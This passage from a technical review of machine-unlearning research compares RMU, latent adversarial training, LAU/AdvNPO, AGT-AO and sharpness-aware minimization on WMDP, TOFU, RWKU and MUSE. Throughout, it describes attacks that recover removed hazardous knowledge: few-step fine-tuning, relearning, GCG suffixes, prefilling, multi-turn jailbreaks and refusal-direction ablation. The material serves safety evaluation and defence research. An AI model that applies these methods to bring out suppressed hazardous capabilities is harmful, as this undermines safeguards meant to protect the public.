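The RMU settings also differed from those used on Zephyr-7B. Che and colleagues list the same RMU settings with and without LAT. They trained layers 5 to 7, with a retain loss weight of 90 (compared with 1,200 on Zephyr-7B) and a steering coefficient of 20 (compared with 6.5). The steering coefficient presumably sets the length of RMU's target vector. The appendix doesn't give LAT's perturbation budget, attacked layer or number of attack steps, so readers can't tell from the paper how strong the training attacker was.

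One plausible guess is that the LAT attacker was too strong. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when they attacked two layers before the RMU layer, they had to reduce the perturbation budget or the attacker would prevent successful unlearning. A milder form of this problem could leave a model at 32% instead of 26%. They also warn that LAT is difficult to tune and that results depend heavily on the data, the attacked layers and the perturbation size. Che and colleagues tuned their methods for gradual progress across the eight checkpoints and a high final score, but they don't report how much they tuned the LAT attacker.

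The choice of checkpoint is a less likely explanation. The table shows the LAT checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. A LAT checkpoint that reached plain RMU's 26% would have gained 6 points of forgetting, so it would have been selected unless it also lost at least about 6 more points of general ability. A different selection rule might therefore have shown stronger forgetting, but with considerably worse side effects. Researchers can check this explanation against the full results for all 64 checkpoints, which are available through Hugging Face's *LLM GAT* page.

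Chance may account for much of the gap. Che and colleagues appear to have trained each method once, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used three random seeds. The standard errors in the earlier experiment imply standard deviations of about 4.7 points between single runs of plain RMU and 1.4 points between runs with LAT. The difference between one run of each would then have a standard deviation of

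$$\sqrt{4.7^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 4.9$$

so a 6-point difference between single runs would not be unusual. The variation on Llama may be larger or smaller, and three seeds give only a rough estimate. The new result does not prove that LAT harms RMU, but it does show that the original improvement is not dependable.

Casper, one of the shared authors, was similarly modest about LAT in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), a talk he gave soon after the benchmark appeared. He said LAT had helped but had not solved the problem as he had hoped.

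### How quickly fine-tuning restores the knowledge

Che and colleagues conclude that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods. Tampering restored more than 30 points of biology accuracy for every method that preserved general ability. According to the main text, every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists one attack with 25 steps and three with 50, all four using 400 examples.

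In the most striking result, a single gradient step on a batch of 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The texts came from WMDP's biology retain set, which contains no hazardous material. So little training must mostly have revived knowledge that was still in the weights, as with relearning from two texts.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. By the team's count, each fine-tuning attack needed 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. The activation attack needed 600 of each, and GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. These counts understate the compute used by the longer fine-tuning attacks in the appendix and don't account for differences in text length, but the gap is too large for either problem to change the comparison.

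Resistance to relearning has improved since then. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B with a filtered version of WMDP. Retraining raised biology accuracy from 26.7% to 49.8% for plain RMU, but only from 22.8% to 26.4% for a new combination of techniques that focuses on less prominent components of the model's representations. The new combination also kept MMLU at 64.5%, compared with 45.5% for plain RMU. Unlike TAR, it resisted retraining without ruining the model, but a single retraining test is narrower than the full set of attacks that Che and colleagues used.

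### Tampering as a guide to unseen prompts

Che and colleagues also tested the idea behind LAT, that vulnerability to activation attacks reveals vulnerability to prompts nobody has tried. They recorded how much each of the eleven attacks raised biology accuracy in each of the 65 models, then applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores so that badly damaged models had less influence.

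Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had exploited eleven unrelated weaknesses of similar importance, three components would have explained only about 27%. The largest component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology texts from the other attacks. Correlations between the success rates of different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Nearly all of the 65 models were checkpoints from eight training runs, so the analysis is weaker evidence about unlearning methods in general than it would be with 65 independent models.

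The success of attacks on input vectors, activations and pruned weights, and of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, predicted how well prompt attacks would work. Fine-tuning on biology texts gave a conservative estimate. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. With four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt attack outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

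Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, contributed a private prompt attack that the other researchers could not inspect. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success, but the correlations were weaker overall, and the paper doesn't list activation attacks among the attacks that still did. This raises doubts about LAT, because a private attack is a better stand-in for an unforeseen prompt than a familiar attack like GCG.

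The correlations also don't show that training a model to resist activation attacks would protect it from prompt attacks. The more a checkpoint has forgotten, the more there is for any attack to restore, so the gains from different attacks can rise together as unlearning progresses, even if the attacks work in different ways. Weighting models by their unlearning scores reduces this problem but does not remove it. Training against activation attacks could also break the correlation by teaching the model to resist those perturbations while leaving it just as vulnerable to prompts.

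Comparing RMU with and without LAT tests the causal claim more directly, and the best prompt attack gained almost the same amount from both. The comparison has little room to show a benefit, since plain RMU already resists prompts fairly well. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured this resistance on Zephyr-7B with a ratio of answer length to prompt length, like the one in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. RMU cut the median ratio for WMDP's biology material from 2.50 to 1.25, while NPO cut it only to 1.58. RMU left the median for chemistry, which was not an unlearning target, at 1.67.

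In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested the same eight methods with simpler prompts. They rewrote biology questions as poems or conversations, translated them, replaced technical terms, and added irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi. Neither version of RMU became much more accurate with these prompts. Plain RMU scored close to the original model on a shortened MMLU, but RMU with LAT scored lower, so part of the LAT version's apparent robustness may come from a general loss of ability. Che and colleagues saw no such loss on the full MMLU.

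Plain RMU's low score partly reflects how invalid replies were scored. Only about 40% of its replies were a valid answer letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the rest at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, which lowered the average to about 31%. However, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters gave similar overall results, and linear probes found no meaningful information about the answers. Bad formatting therefore does not seem to have hidden much knowledge that these methods could detect.

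ELM was much less robust. Adding Hindi text before the question raised its biology accuracy on Zephyr-7B to 57.3%, close to the original model's 66.5%, and probes could again recover the answers from its hidden states. In the larger benchmark, the best prompt attack on ELM reached only 38% on Llama, while tampering reached 71%. The base models differ, but the Hindi prompt is the kind of attack that prompt tests can miss and a fine-tuning test can warn about.

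Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning should be a goal even for companies that keep their weights private. If fine-tuning on a few examples cannot bring out a harmful capability, prompts probably cannot either. Resistance to activation attacks is much weaker evidence of resistance to prompts, because activation attacks did not consistently outperform prompts. Adding LAT to ELM would test LAT's value against unseen prompts better than adding it to RMU, because ELM has a known weakness that the attacks used in training would not have covered.

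## Latent attacks added to gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

When RMU is combined with LAT, the attacker and the trainer optimize different quantities. The gradient ascent and NPO losses are computed from the model's output, so with them the attacker and the trainer can both target the probability of the forgotten answer. Sheshadri and colleagues had already done this with their bounded version of gradient ascent. Yuan and colleagues generalized the idea as Latent Adversarial Unlearning (LAU), and a later method, AGT-AO, added rules for when the attacker may act.

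### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

LAU alternates between attacker and trainer in the same way as targeted LAT. In the attack stage, the attacker takes six gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ at one layer that makes the forgotten answer likely again. In the defense stage, the trainer updates the weights with $\delta$ in place. With $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ again standing for the layers before and after the attack, the cross-entropy of the answer is

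$$C_\theta(x,y;\delta) = -\log P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)$$

and the training problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa} C_\theta(x,y;\delta)\Big]$$

Cross-entropy is low when the model assigns the answer high probability, so the attacker minimizes it and the trainer maximizes it. The paper calls its loss a "negative cross-entropy", but with the sign flipped, the attacker would suppress the answer and the trainer would restore it.

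The first variant, AdvGA, is gradient ascent under attack. It minimizes $-C_\theta(x,y;\delta^*)$, where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation from the attack stage. The second, AdvNPO, puts the perturbed model into the NPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AdvNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\delta^*)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

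The paper prints a ratio of losses here instead of a ratio of probabilities. The version above follows the standard NPO loss, which the paper aims to extend. Either variant can include a retain loss, weighted equally with the forget loss.

In AdvNPO, the attack perturbs the model being trained but not the reference model, so it can raise the weight that NPO gives an answer. In the earlier 100-token example, plain NPO's weight had fallen to 0.002, so the answer hardly affected training any more. If an attack restores each token to 90% of its original probability, the weight rises to 0.52 and the answer affects training again. Gradient ascent has no such weight. Its gradient with respect to a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the more the attack raises a token's probability, the weaker the correction. This may be why the attack helped NPO much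 more than gradient ascent.

Yuan and colleagues attacked layer 4 in their main experiments. They don't report the value of $\kappa$, so readers can't tell how strong the attacker was or compare its budget with those in other papers.

### Forgetting famous people and news articles

For RWKU, Yuan and colleagues chose ten famous people as targets. They used text the original model generated about each person as the forget set, and similar texts about unrelated people as the retain set. They trained for one epoch, then tested the model with questions about the target and about neighboring facts. After unlearning J.K. Rowling, for example, the model should still be able to name Harry Potter's best friends.

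The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the score without an attacker, then with one. Lower is better for the target and higher is better for neighboring facts.

| Forget loss | Retain loss | Llama 3, target | Llama 3, neighbors | Llama 3.1, target | Llama 3.1, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
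| Gradient ascent | none | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 |
| Gradient ascent | training loss | 68.8 → 62.6 | 81.4 → 79.7 | 56.3 → 42.0 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent | KL divergence | 66.1 → 54.0 | 75.5 → 69.9 | 59.7 → 49.2 | 64.6 → 59.8 |
| NPO | none | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 |
| NPO | training loss | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 | 40.5 → 20.2 | 70.3 → 61.1 |
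| NPO | KL divergence | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 | 41.4 → 20.7 | 71.6 → 63.0 |

The abstract reports that the methods improve forgetting by "over 53.5%" and reduce neighboring knowledge by less than 11.6% (the introduction gives 11.3%). The abstract's wording makes these sound like limits, but 53.5% and 11.3% are averages over the two models for one variant, AdvNPO with a KL retain loss. Only three of the twelve comparisons reach a 53.5% improvement, and five lose more than 11.6% of neighboring knowledge. AdvNPO reduced the target score by 50% to 62%, while AdvGA reduced it by only 9% to 42%. AdvGA's largest reduction, on Llama 3.1 without a retain loss, also seriously damaged other knowledge. The neighbor score fell to 24.3, and the score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 48.7 to 28.8.

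These percentages also compare each method with its plain version, which had already damaged neighboring knowledge. The neighbor score for AdvNPO with a KL retain loss was 21% lower than the original Llama 3's, about twice the 10.6% drop that the paper reports for that run.

An attacker might improve the trade-off between forgetting and damage, or it might only push the model further along the same trade-off. On Llama 3 with a KL retain loss, plain NPO removed 31.5 points of target knowledge and 10.0 points of neighboring knowledge. Adding the attacker removed a further 25.9 and 8.2 points, almost the same ratio. On Llama 3.1, plain NPO removed only 0.4 points of neighboring knowledge, and adding the attacker removed another 8.6. Longer training with plain NPO might have given similar results. To rule this out, the team would have had to train plain NPO until it forgot as much as AdvNPO and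 then compare the damage.

The results for RWKU's handwritten adversarial questions are more encouraging. On Llama 3 with a KL retain loss, the attacker reduced the score on these questions from 43.2 to 16.0, a slightly larger proportional drop than on plain questions. General reasoning and truthfulness scores barely changed. The membership scores, which measure the model's loss on given texts (higher when it predicts them less well), are harder to interpret. Forgetting should raise the loss on texts about the target. On Llama 3.1, however, every attacked version had a lower loss than its plain counterpart, both on these texts and on texts about other subjects. With a KL retain loss, the loss on texts about the target fell from 234.4 for NPO to 88.9 for AdvNPO. The paper doesn't explain these lower losses.

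The gains were smaller on MUSE's news articles, where the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and ability. AdvNPO reduced the score on questions about the articles by 12.5% or 21.4%, depending on the retain loss. AdvGA without a retain loss reduced word-for-word reproduction by 69%, but from a score that plain gradient ascent had somehow raised to 73.5, compared with 58.4 in the original model.

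The results were worst on MUSE's privacy measure. The score should be within 5 points of zero, and a strongly negative value means an outsider can still tell that the articles were in the training data. The original model scored −99.8. No version with an attacker scored closer to zero than −82.2, and adding the attacker to NPO without a retain loss moved the score from −25.4 to −95.5.

### AdvNPO under a suffix attack

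Yuan and colleagues also ran their suffix search against ten AdvNPO models, tuning the suffixes on the test questions. The suffixes raised the scores of plain NPO models nearly twice as much as the scores of AdvNPO models. Suffixes tuned on the original model had worked well against plain NPO but gained little against AdvNPO. These results are better evidence for latent attacks than the RMU experiments, where adding LAT hardly changed how many points an attack restored. Here the number fell by about half, even though the AdvNPO models had forgotten more and so had more to recover.

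The team did not try soft prompts, activation edits, retraining or probes on the hardened models. They also did not check whether plain NPO, if it forgot as much as AdvNPO, would resist suffixes equally well.

Two further experiments, each on a single unlearned model, tested the attacker's settings. When the attack was moved between layers, it worked best in early layers, except the embedding layer, where it had no effect. In late layers, the results approached those of plain NPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a perturbation at the embedding layer rewrites the whole prompt, whereas a real attacker only adds a suffix. But a perturbation at layer 4 isn't confined to a suffix either. The fixed budget $\kappa$ may explain the results better, because residual-stream activations usually grow with depth. The same $\kappa$ could therefore overwhelm the embeddings but be too small to matter near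 the output.

Using too few or too many attack steps weakened forgetting. With no steps, the perturbation is a small random vector, and even this gave better forgetting than plain NPO. Part of LAU's benefit therefore comes from training with noise and does not require an attack.

### AGT-AO: deciding when to attack

In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose adversarial gating training with adaptive orthogonality (AGT-AO) out of concern that attacks can destabilize unlearning. The method's forget loss is a version of SimNPO, which drops NPO's reference model and divides the log probability of an answer by the answer's length. This division keeps long answers from dropping out of training much earlier than short ones.

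The attacker perturbs layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model. For each update, it takes four steps of projected gradient descent to raise the full training loss $\mathcal{L}$, using only the sign of each gradient component. An L-infinity bound limits each component of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whereas LAU limits the length of the whole vector, which lets its attacker concentrate the perturbation in a few components. In a model with 4,096 components per token, the L-infinity bound allows a length of up to $64\epsilon$ at each token. The paper doesn't give the value of $\epsilon$.

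For the first of five epochs, training proceeds without any attacks. After that, the attacker acts only when the gradient of the training loss is small:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|_2 < \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.6\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{warmup}}\|_2$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 60% of the gradient's norm at the end of the first epoch. When the norm exceeds $\tau$, the trainer makes an ordinary unlearning update.

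A first-order approximation shows why early attacks can cause trouble. If $h$ is the activation under attack, the worst perturbation raises the forget loss to about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_f(h+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell_f(h) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_h \ell_f(h)\|_1$$

so the trainer must also reduce the second term, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the activations. Early in unlearning, the answer's probability falls from near certainty through the middle range, where small changes in the activations affect it most. The second term is then probably large and varies a lot between batches. The weights are also changing quickly, so the worst perturbation for one update may be quite different from the worst one for the next, and successive updates can pull the model in different directions. The same weights support ordinary abilities, which suffer from these swings.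 Early attacks are also less useful, because the model still gives the answer without help and the attacker has no hidden knowledge to find.

Li, Zhang and colleagues treat a small gradient as a sign that training has reached a flat region. But the gradient measures slope, not curvature, and it can also be small because the forget loss has stopped responding to an example. The gate is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

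### The gradient-conflict penalty

The other part of AGT-AO deals with conflicts between forgetting and retaining. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. A small update of size $\eta$ that lowers only the forget loss changes the retain loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_r \approx -\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

If the dot product is negative, forgetting raises the retain loss. AGT-AO then adds a penalty to the training loss:

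$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma} & \text{if } g_f\cdot g_r < 0 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, falls toward 0.5 as they approach a right angle, and then drops abruptly to zero. The penalty steers training toward weights at which the two gradients no longer conflict, but it does not remove the conflicting part of an update. The team also tried a stricter version that removed the conflict by projection, which lowered model utility on TOFU from 0.59 to 0.47.

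### Results against LAT

The next table compares AGT-AO with other methods on TOFU, where Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 10% of the invented authors, and on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with Zephyr-7B. KUR, the "knowledge unlearning ratio", averages four measures of how well the model still reproduces the forgotten answers. Fluency is a classifier's estimate of how unlike gibberish the output is.

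| Method | TOFU KUR | TOFU utility | TOFU fluency | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU computer security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 43.4 | 57.8 | 66 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45 |
| LAT | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 26.4 | 55.9 | 46 |
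| AGT-AO | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 25.3 | 58.3 | 68 |

AGT-AO's main advantage over LAT is that it preserves more of the model's ability. On WMDP-Cyber, both methods score close to guessing and differ by only 1.1 points. AGT-AO kept TOFU utility at the original 0.59, while LAT reduced it to 0.41. On MMLU, AGT-AO scored 58.3%, slightly above the original model, and LAT scored 55.9%. The largest gap is in computer security, a harmless subject close to the forgotten one, where AGT-AO scored 68% and LAT 46%. On MUSE, after unlearning the news articles, AGT-AO scored 0.33 on retain-set questions and LAT 0.22, compared with 0.36 for a retrained model.

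The TOFU result is less impressive as evidence of true forgetting. The retrained model, which never saw the authors, has a KUR of 0.29 because plausible guesses overlap with the real answers. AGT-AO's KUR of 0.01 is much further from this ideal than SimNPO's. Each model is also still easy to distinguish from the retrained one in a statistical test. The logarithm of the test's p-value was −9.43 for AGT-AO and −12.50 for LAT, where zero would be a perfect match. The paper's example replies suggest why. When asked about a forgotten author, the AGT-AO model replies that it has no information about anyone of that name, whereas the retrained model would presumably guess.

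### What the LAT baseline was

The AGT-AO paper cites *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) for its LAT baseline, but that study examines how LAT changes the way Llama-2-7B-chat represents refusals and contains no unlearning method. The formula in the AGT-AO appendix is instead the bounded forget loss, $-\log(1-p)$ under attack, that Sheshadri and colleagues used for gradient ascent with LAT. It has no retain loss, but Sheshadri and colleagues trained with one and with ordinary instruction data. If the baseline lacked both, a large loss of utility would be unsurprising. The appendix also omits the baseline's attacked layer and perturbation budget, so its tuning is unknown. The baseline probably wasn't RMU with LAT, which had worked better on WMDP in the original experiments. The gap between 0.59 and 0.41 can't be attributed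 to the gate or the penalty, because the two methods also differ in their forget loss and perhaps in their retain loss.

Other results also warrant caution. The RMU results on WMDP exactly match those published with the benchmark, so the team may have copied them. The benchmark's RMU model had unlearned biology as well as cybersecurity, so its loss of general ability looks worse next to a model that unlearned only cybersecurity. One gradient-ascent baseline on TOFU has a KUR of 1.44, but KUR is an average of four proportions and cannot exceed 1. The paper also reports averages over three evaluations without their spread.

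### Separating the attacker, the gate and the penalty

Ablations provide a better comparison because they remove one component at a time and keep the rest of the method fixed. The table below arranges the TOFU results by whether the method included the attacker (with its gate) and the penalty. The first row is the SimNPO baseline, which has nearly the same losses but was not part of the ablation, so its settings may differ.

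| Version | KUR | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Attacker only | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Penalty only | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Attacker and penalty | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Adding the attacker to SimNPO reduced KUR from 0.20 to 0.03 but lowered utility from 0.52 to 0.39. Adding the penalty as well raised utility to 0.59 without weakening forgetting. Most of the extra forgetting therefore comes from the attacker.

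Li, Zhang and colleagues instead measure the attacker's contribution by comparing the full method with the penalty-only version, and they conclude that the attacker is essential. But the penalty-only model forgot nothing. Its KUR of 0.94 is higher than the original model's 0.91, so the penalty seems to have blocked unlearning. The comparison therefore counts undoing the penalty's harm as part of the attacker's contribution. They don't explain why the same penalty no longer blocks unlearning when the attacker is present.

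Removing the gate raised KUR from 0.01 to 0.60 and lowered fluency from 0.90 to 0.75. Badly timed attacks can evidently ruin the method, but here they mainly harmed forgetting, whereas the paper warns of a collapse in general ability. Constant attacks may keep restoring the answer faster than training can suppress it. Sheshadri and colleagues had to shrink their attacker's budget in some RMU runs because of the same problem. The ablation doesn't show whether the attack-free first epoch or the later threshold matters more.

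The team also compared the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ with vectors for names from the forget set and the retain set to see what it represents. Its cosine similarity was above 0.6 with the forget-set names and close to zero with the retain-set names. They interpret this as a sign that the attacker targets the right knowledge. It may also mean that the attacker is supplying the forgotten concept, in which case the attack would succeed even if the model no longer stored that concept.

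### Which recovery attacks the team tried

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the forgotten knowledge. The first was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values to save memory. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, and rounding to 4 bits can undo such changes. Recall rose by more than 1,900% in some baselines, while AGT-AO stayed stable. This percentage can exaggerate the recovery if recall started near zero, since a rise from 0.02 to 0.40 is an increase of 1,900%.

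The second attack was relearning on the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained more than 60% of their accuracy within 20 steps, while the AGT-AO model recovered more slowly than the RMU or LAT models. On TOFU, the forget set contains the answers to the test questions, so even a model that had never seen the fictional authors would learn about them from this attack. Recovery should therefore be compared with how quickly such a model learns. An unlearned model that learns more slowly than that may simply have become resistant to training on those texts.

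The paper reports no tests with optimized prompts, soft prompts, probes or edits to activations, although AGT-AO trains specifically against such edits. A study of refusal by Abbas and colleagues, which the paper cites by mistake, suggests another test. They found the direction in activation space that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removed it while the model ran. With that direction removed, a model trained with LAT refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard chat model (a difference within the margin of error) and 38.1% for a model trained against attacks on its input vectors. If AGT-AO withholds forgotten facts by refusing, as its example replies suggest, the same edit might bring those facts back.

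## Training against changes to the weights

Latent adversarial training perturbs only activations, which may explain why it hardly slowed relearning in the RMU experiments. Fan and colleagues let the simulated attacker change the weights instead. Their method adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalize to new data.

### Relearning as a bounded weight change

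Fan and colleagues simplify the relearning attacker in two ways. They assume that the attacker reverses the forget loss, and that the total change to the weights, $\delta$, has a length of at most $\rho$. The unlearning problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta;D_f)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

The attacker in LAT takes several gradient steps to solve the inner problem. SAM uses a single step with a simple formula. Let $g=\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)$ be the gradient of the forget loss. For a small change to the weights,

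$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta\cdot g$$

The dot product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$ and uses the whole budget, so the worst perturbation and the loss it causes are approximately

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|_2$$

SAM minimizes the ordinary forget loss plus a penalty on the length of that loss's gradient. If a small change to the weights would bring the knowledge back, the gradient is long and the penalty is high.

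This penalty also involves curvature. Its own gradient is $\rho Hg/\|g\|_2$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights, but SAM does not need it, because the gradient at the shifted weights already contains the same term:

$$\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx g+\rho\,H\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

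For each batch, the trainer computes the forget gradient, shifts the weights by $\delta^*$, and computes the forget gradient again. It then returns to the unshifted weights and updates them with this second gradient and the usual retain gradient.

The curvature of the forget loss affects how much an attacker can raise it by changing the weights. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $w$ is a single weight and $a$ is the curvature. The minimum loss is zero for any positive $a$, so plain unlearning does not favor low curvature over high. However, an attacker who can move $w$ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss to 0.5 when $a = 100$, but only to 0.005 when $a = 1$.

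The first-order formula does not capture this difference at the exact bottom of each valley, where the gradient is zero. But training on small batches rarely keeps the weights there. If $w$ is 0.01 from the bottom, SAM evaluates the gradient at a distance of 0.11, where the slope is 11 in the steep valley and 0.11 in the shallow one. Updates in the steep valley are therefore a hundred times as large, which tends to push the weights out of it.

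With NPO as the forget loss, the perturbation also brings nearly forgotten examples back into training, as the activation attack does in AdvNPO.

### What SAM gained on WMDP and MUSE

Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology texts from Zephyr-7B with $\rho=0.01$. They then fine-tuned each model on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set examples for one epoch, or on 20 examples for up to three epochs, and averaged the results over five random draws of examples. They also compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

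- Random smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, instead of using the worst change.
- A gradient penalty adds $\rho\|g\|_2$ to the loss explicitly.
- Curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes after a small step along $g$.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from several points late in training.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The original model scores about 64% in biology and 58% on MMLU.

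| Method | MMLU | Biology, no attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
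| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

SAM protected NPO against the weakest attack, in which relearning on 20 examples restored 17 points of accuracy to plain NPO but only 4 to the version with SAM. Both versions started from the same accuracy, unlike in the LAT experiments with RMU, so the difference reflects resistance to relearning. But SAM only slowed relearning, since 60 examples brought the SAM model back to 55%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Unlearning had also lowered the NPO models' MMLU scores by about 14 points, so this protection applied to models that were already damaged.

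Every smoothing method helped somewhat. SAM and the gradient penalty minimize the same quantity to first order, yet their scores after three epochs differ by 16 points. Either the approximation misses something important or the result depends heavily on tuning. The paper gives no error bars to help decide between these explanations.

SAM helped RMU least. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can change every layer. Fan and colleagues found that perturbing layers 1 to 7 worked better than perturbing only those three layers, which suggests that the simulated attack should cover as much of the network as a real attacker can change.

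The gains on MUSE were smaller. Relearning the Harry Potter books raised word-for-word reproduction from zero to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 in the original model. Scores on questions about the books rose from zero to 45.3 with NPO and 38.3 with SAM. For the news articles, reproduction returned to 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM, not far below the original 58.3. How much data these attacks used is unclear, because the paper's text gives 75 to 125 examples while a figure caption gives 200 to 600.

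*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied the same SAM step to image-captioning models that mention objects missing from the picture. After unlearning without SAM, 140 relearning examples raised the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions with such errors from 41.8% to 48.9%, close to the 49.4% measured before unlearning. With SAM, the share rose only from 34.4% to 34.6%. SAM protected mPLUG-Owl-7B only partly, as its share rose from 37.3% to 45.8%. Permanently suppressing this kind of error may also be easier than permanently removing facts.

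### Adversarial prompts

Fan and colleagues also attacked their WMDP models with a strengthened form of GCG. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning under this attack, while NPO with SAM or random smoothing lost none. They traced the difference to the first few words of the reply, where smoothing changed the model's predictions more than plain NPO did. Plain NPO leaves those predictions close to the original model's, so a prompt that gets the reply started can bring out the rest.

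SAM does not show the same benefit against other prompt attacks. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested Llama-2-7B after unlearning hazardous biology and other harmful material. When they prefilled the first 15 tokens of a harmful answer, 38.2% of the original model's replies were harmful, compared with 31.9% for NPO and 32.5% for NPO with SAM. An attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 21.9% of the time against NPO and 24.1% against NPO with SAM. An automated search for jailbreak prompts almost never succeeded against either. SAM's advantage against GCG may therefore be specific to that attack, or to Fan and colleagues' multiple-choice test. The prefilling result is the most surprising, because supplying the opening words exploits the weakness that SAM should have reduced.

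### How far a real attacker moves

The value $\rho=0.01$ describes a very small change. Zephyr-7B has about 7.2 billion weights, so a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, alters each weight by roughly $1.2\times10^{-7}$. Fine-tuning moves much further. With Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient, the first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this single step has a length of

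$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7.2\times10^{9}}\approx0.85$$

which is 85 times the radius used in training. SAM cannot protect the model by making it safe everywhere the attacker goes. It helps only if flattening the loss in a tiny neighborhood also flattens it further out, and nothing in the derivation guarantees this.

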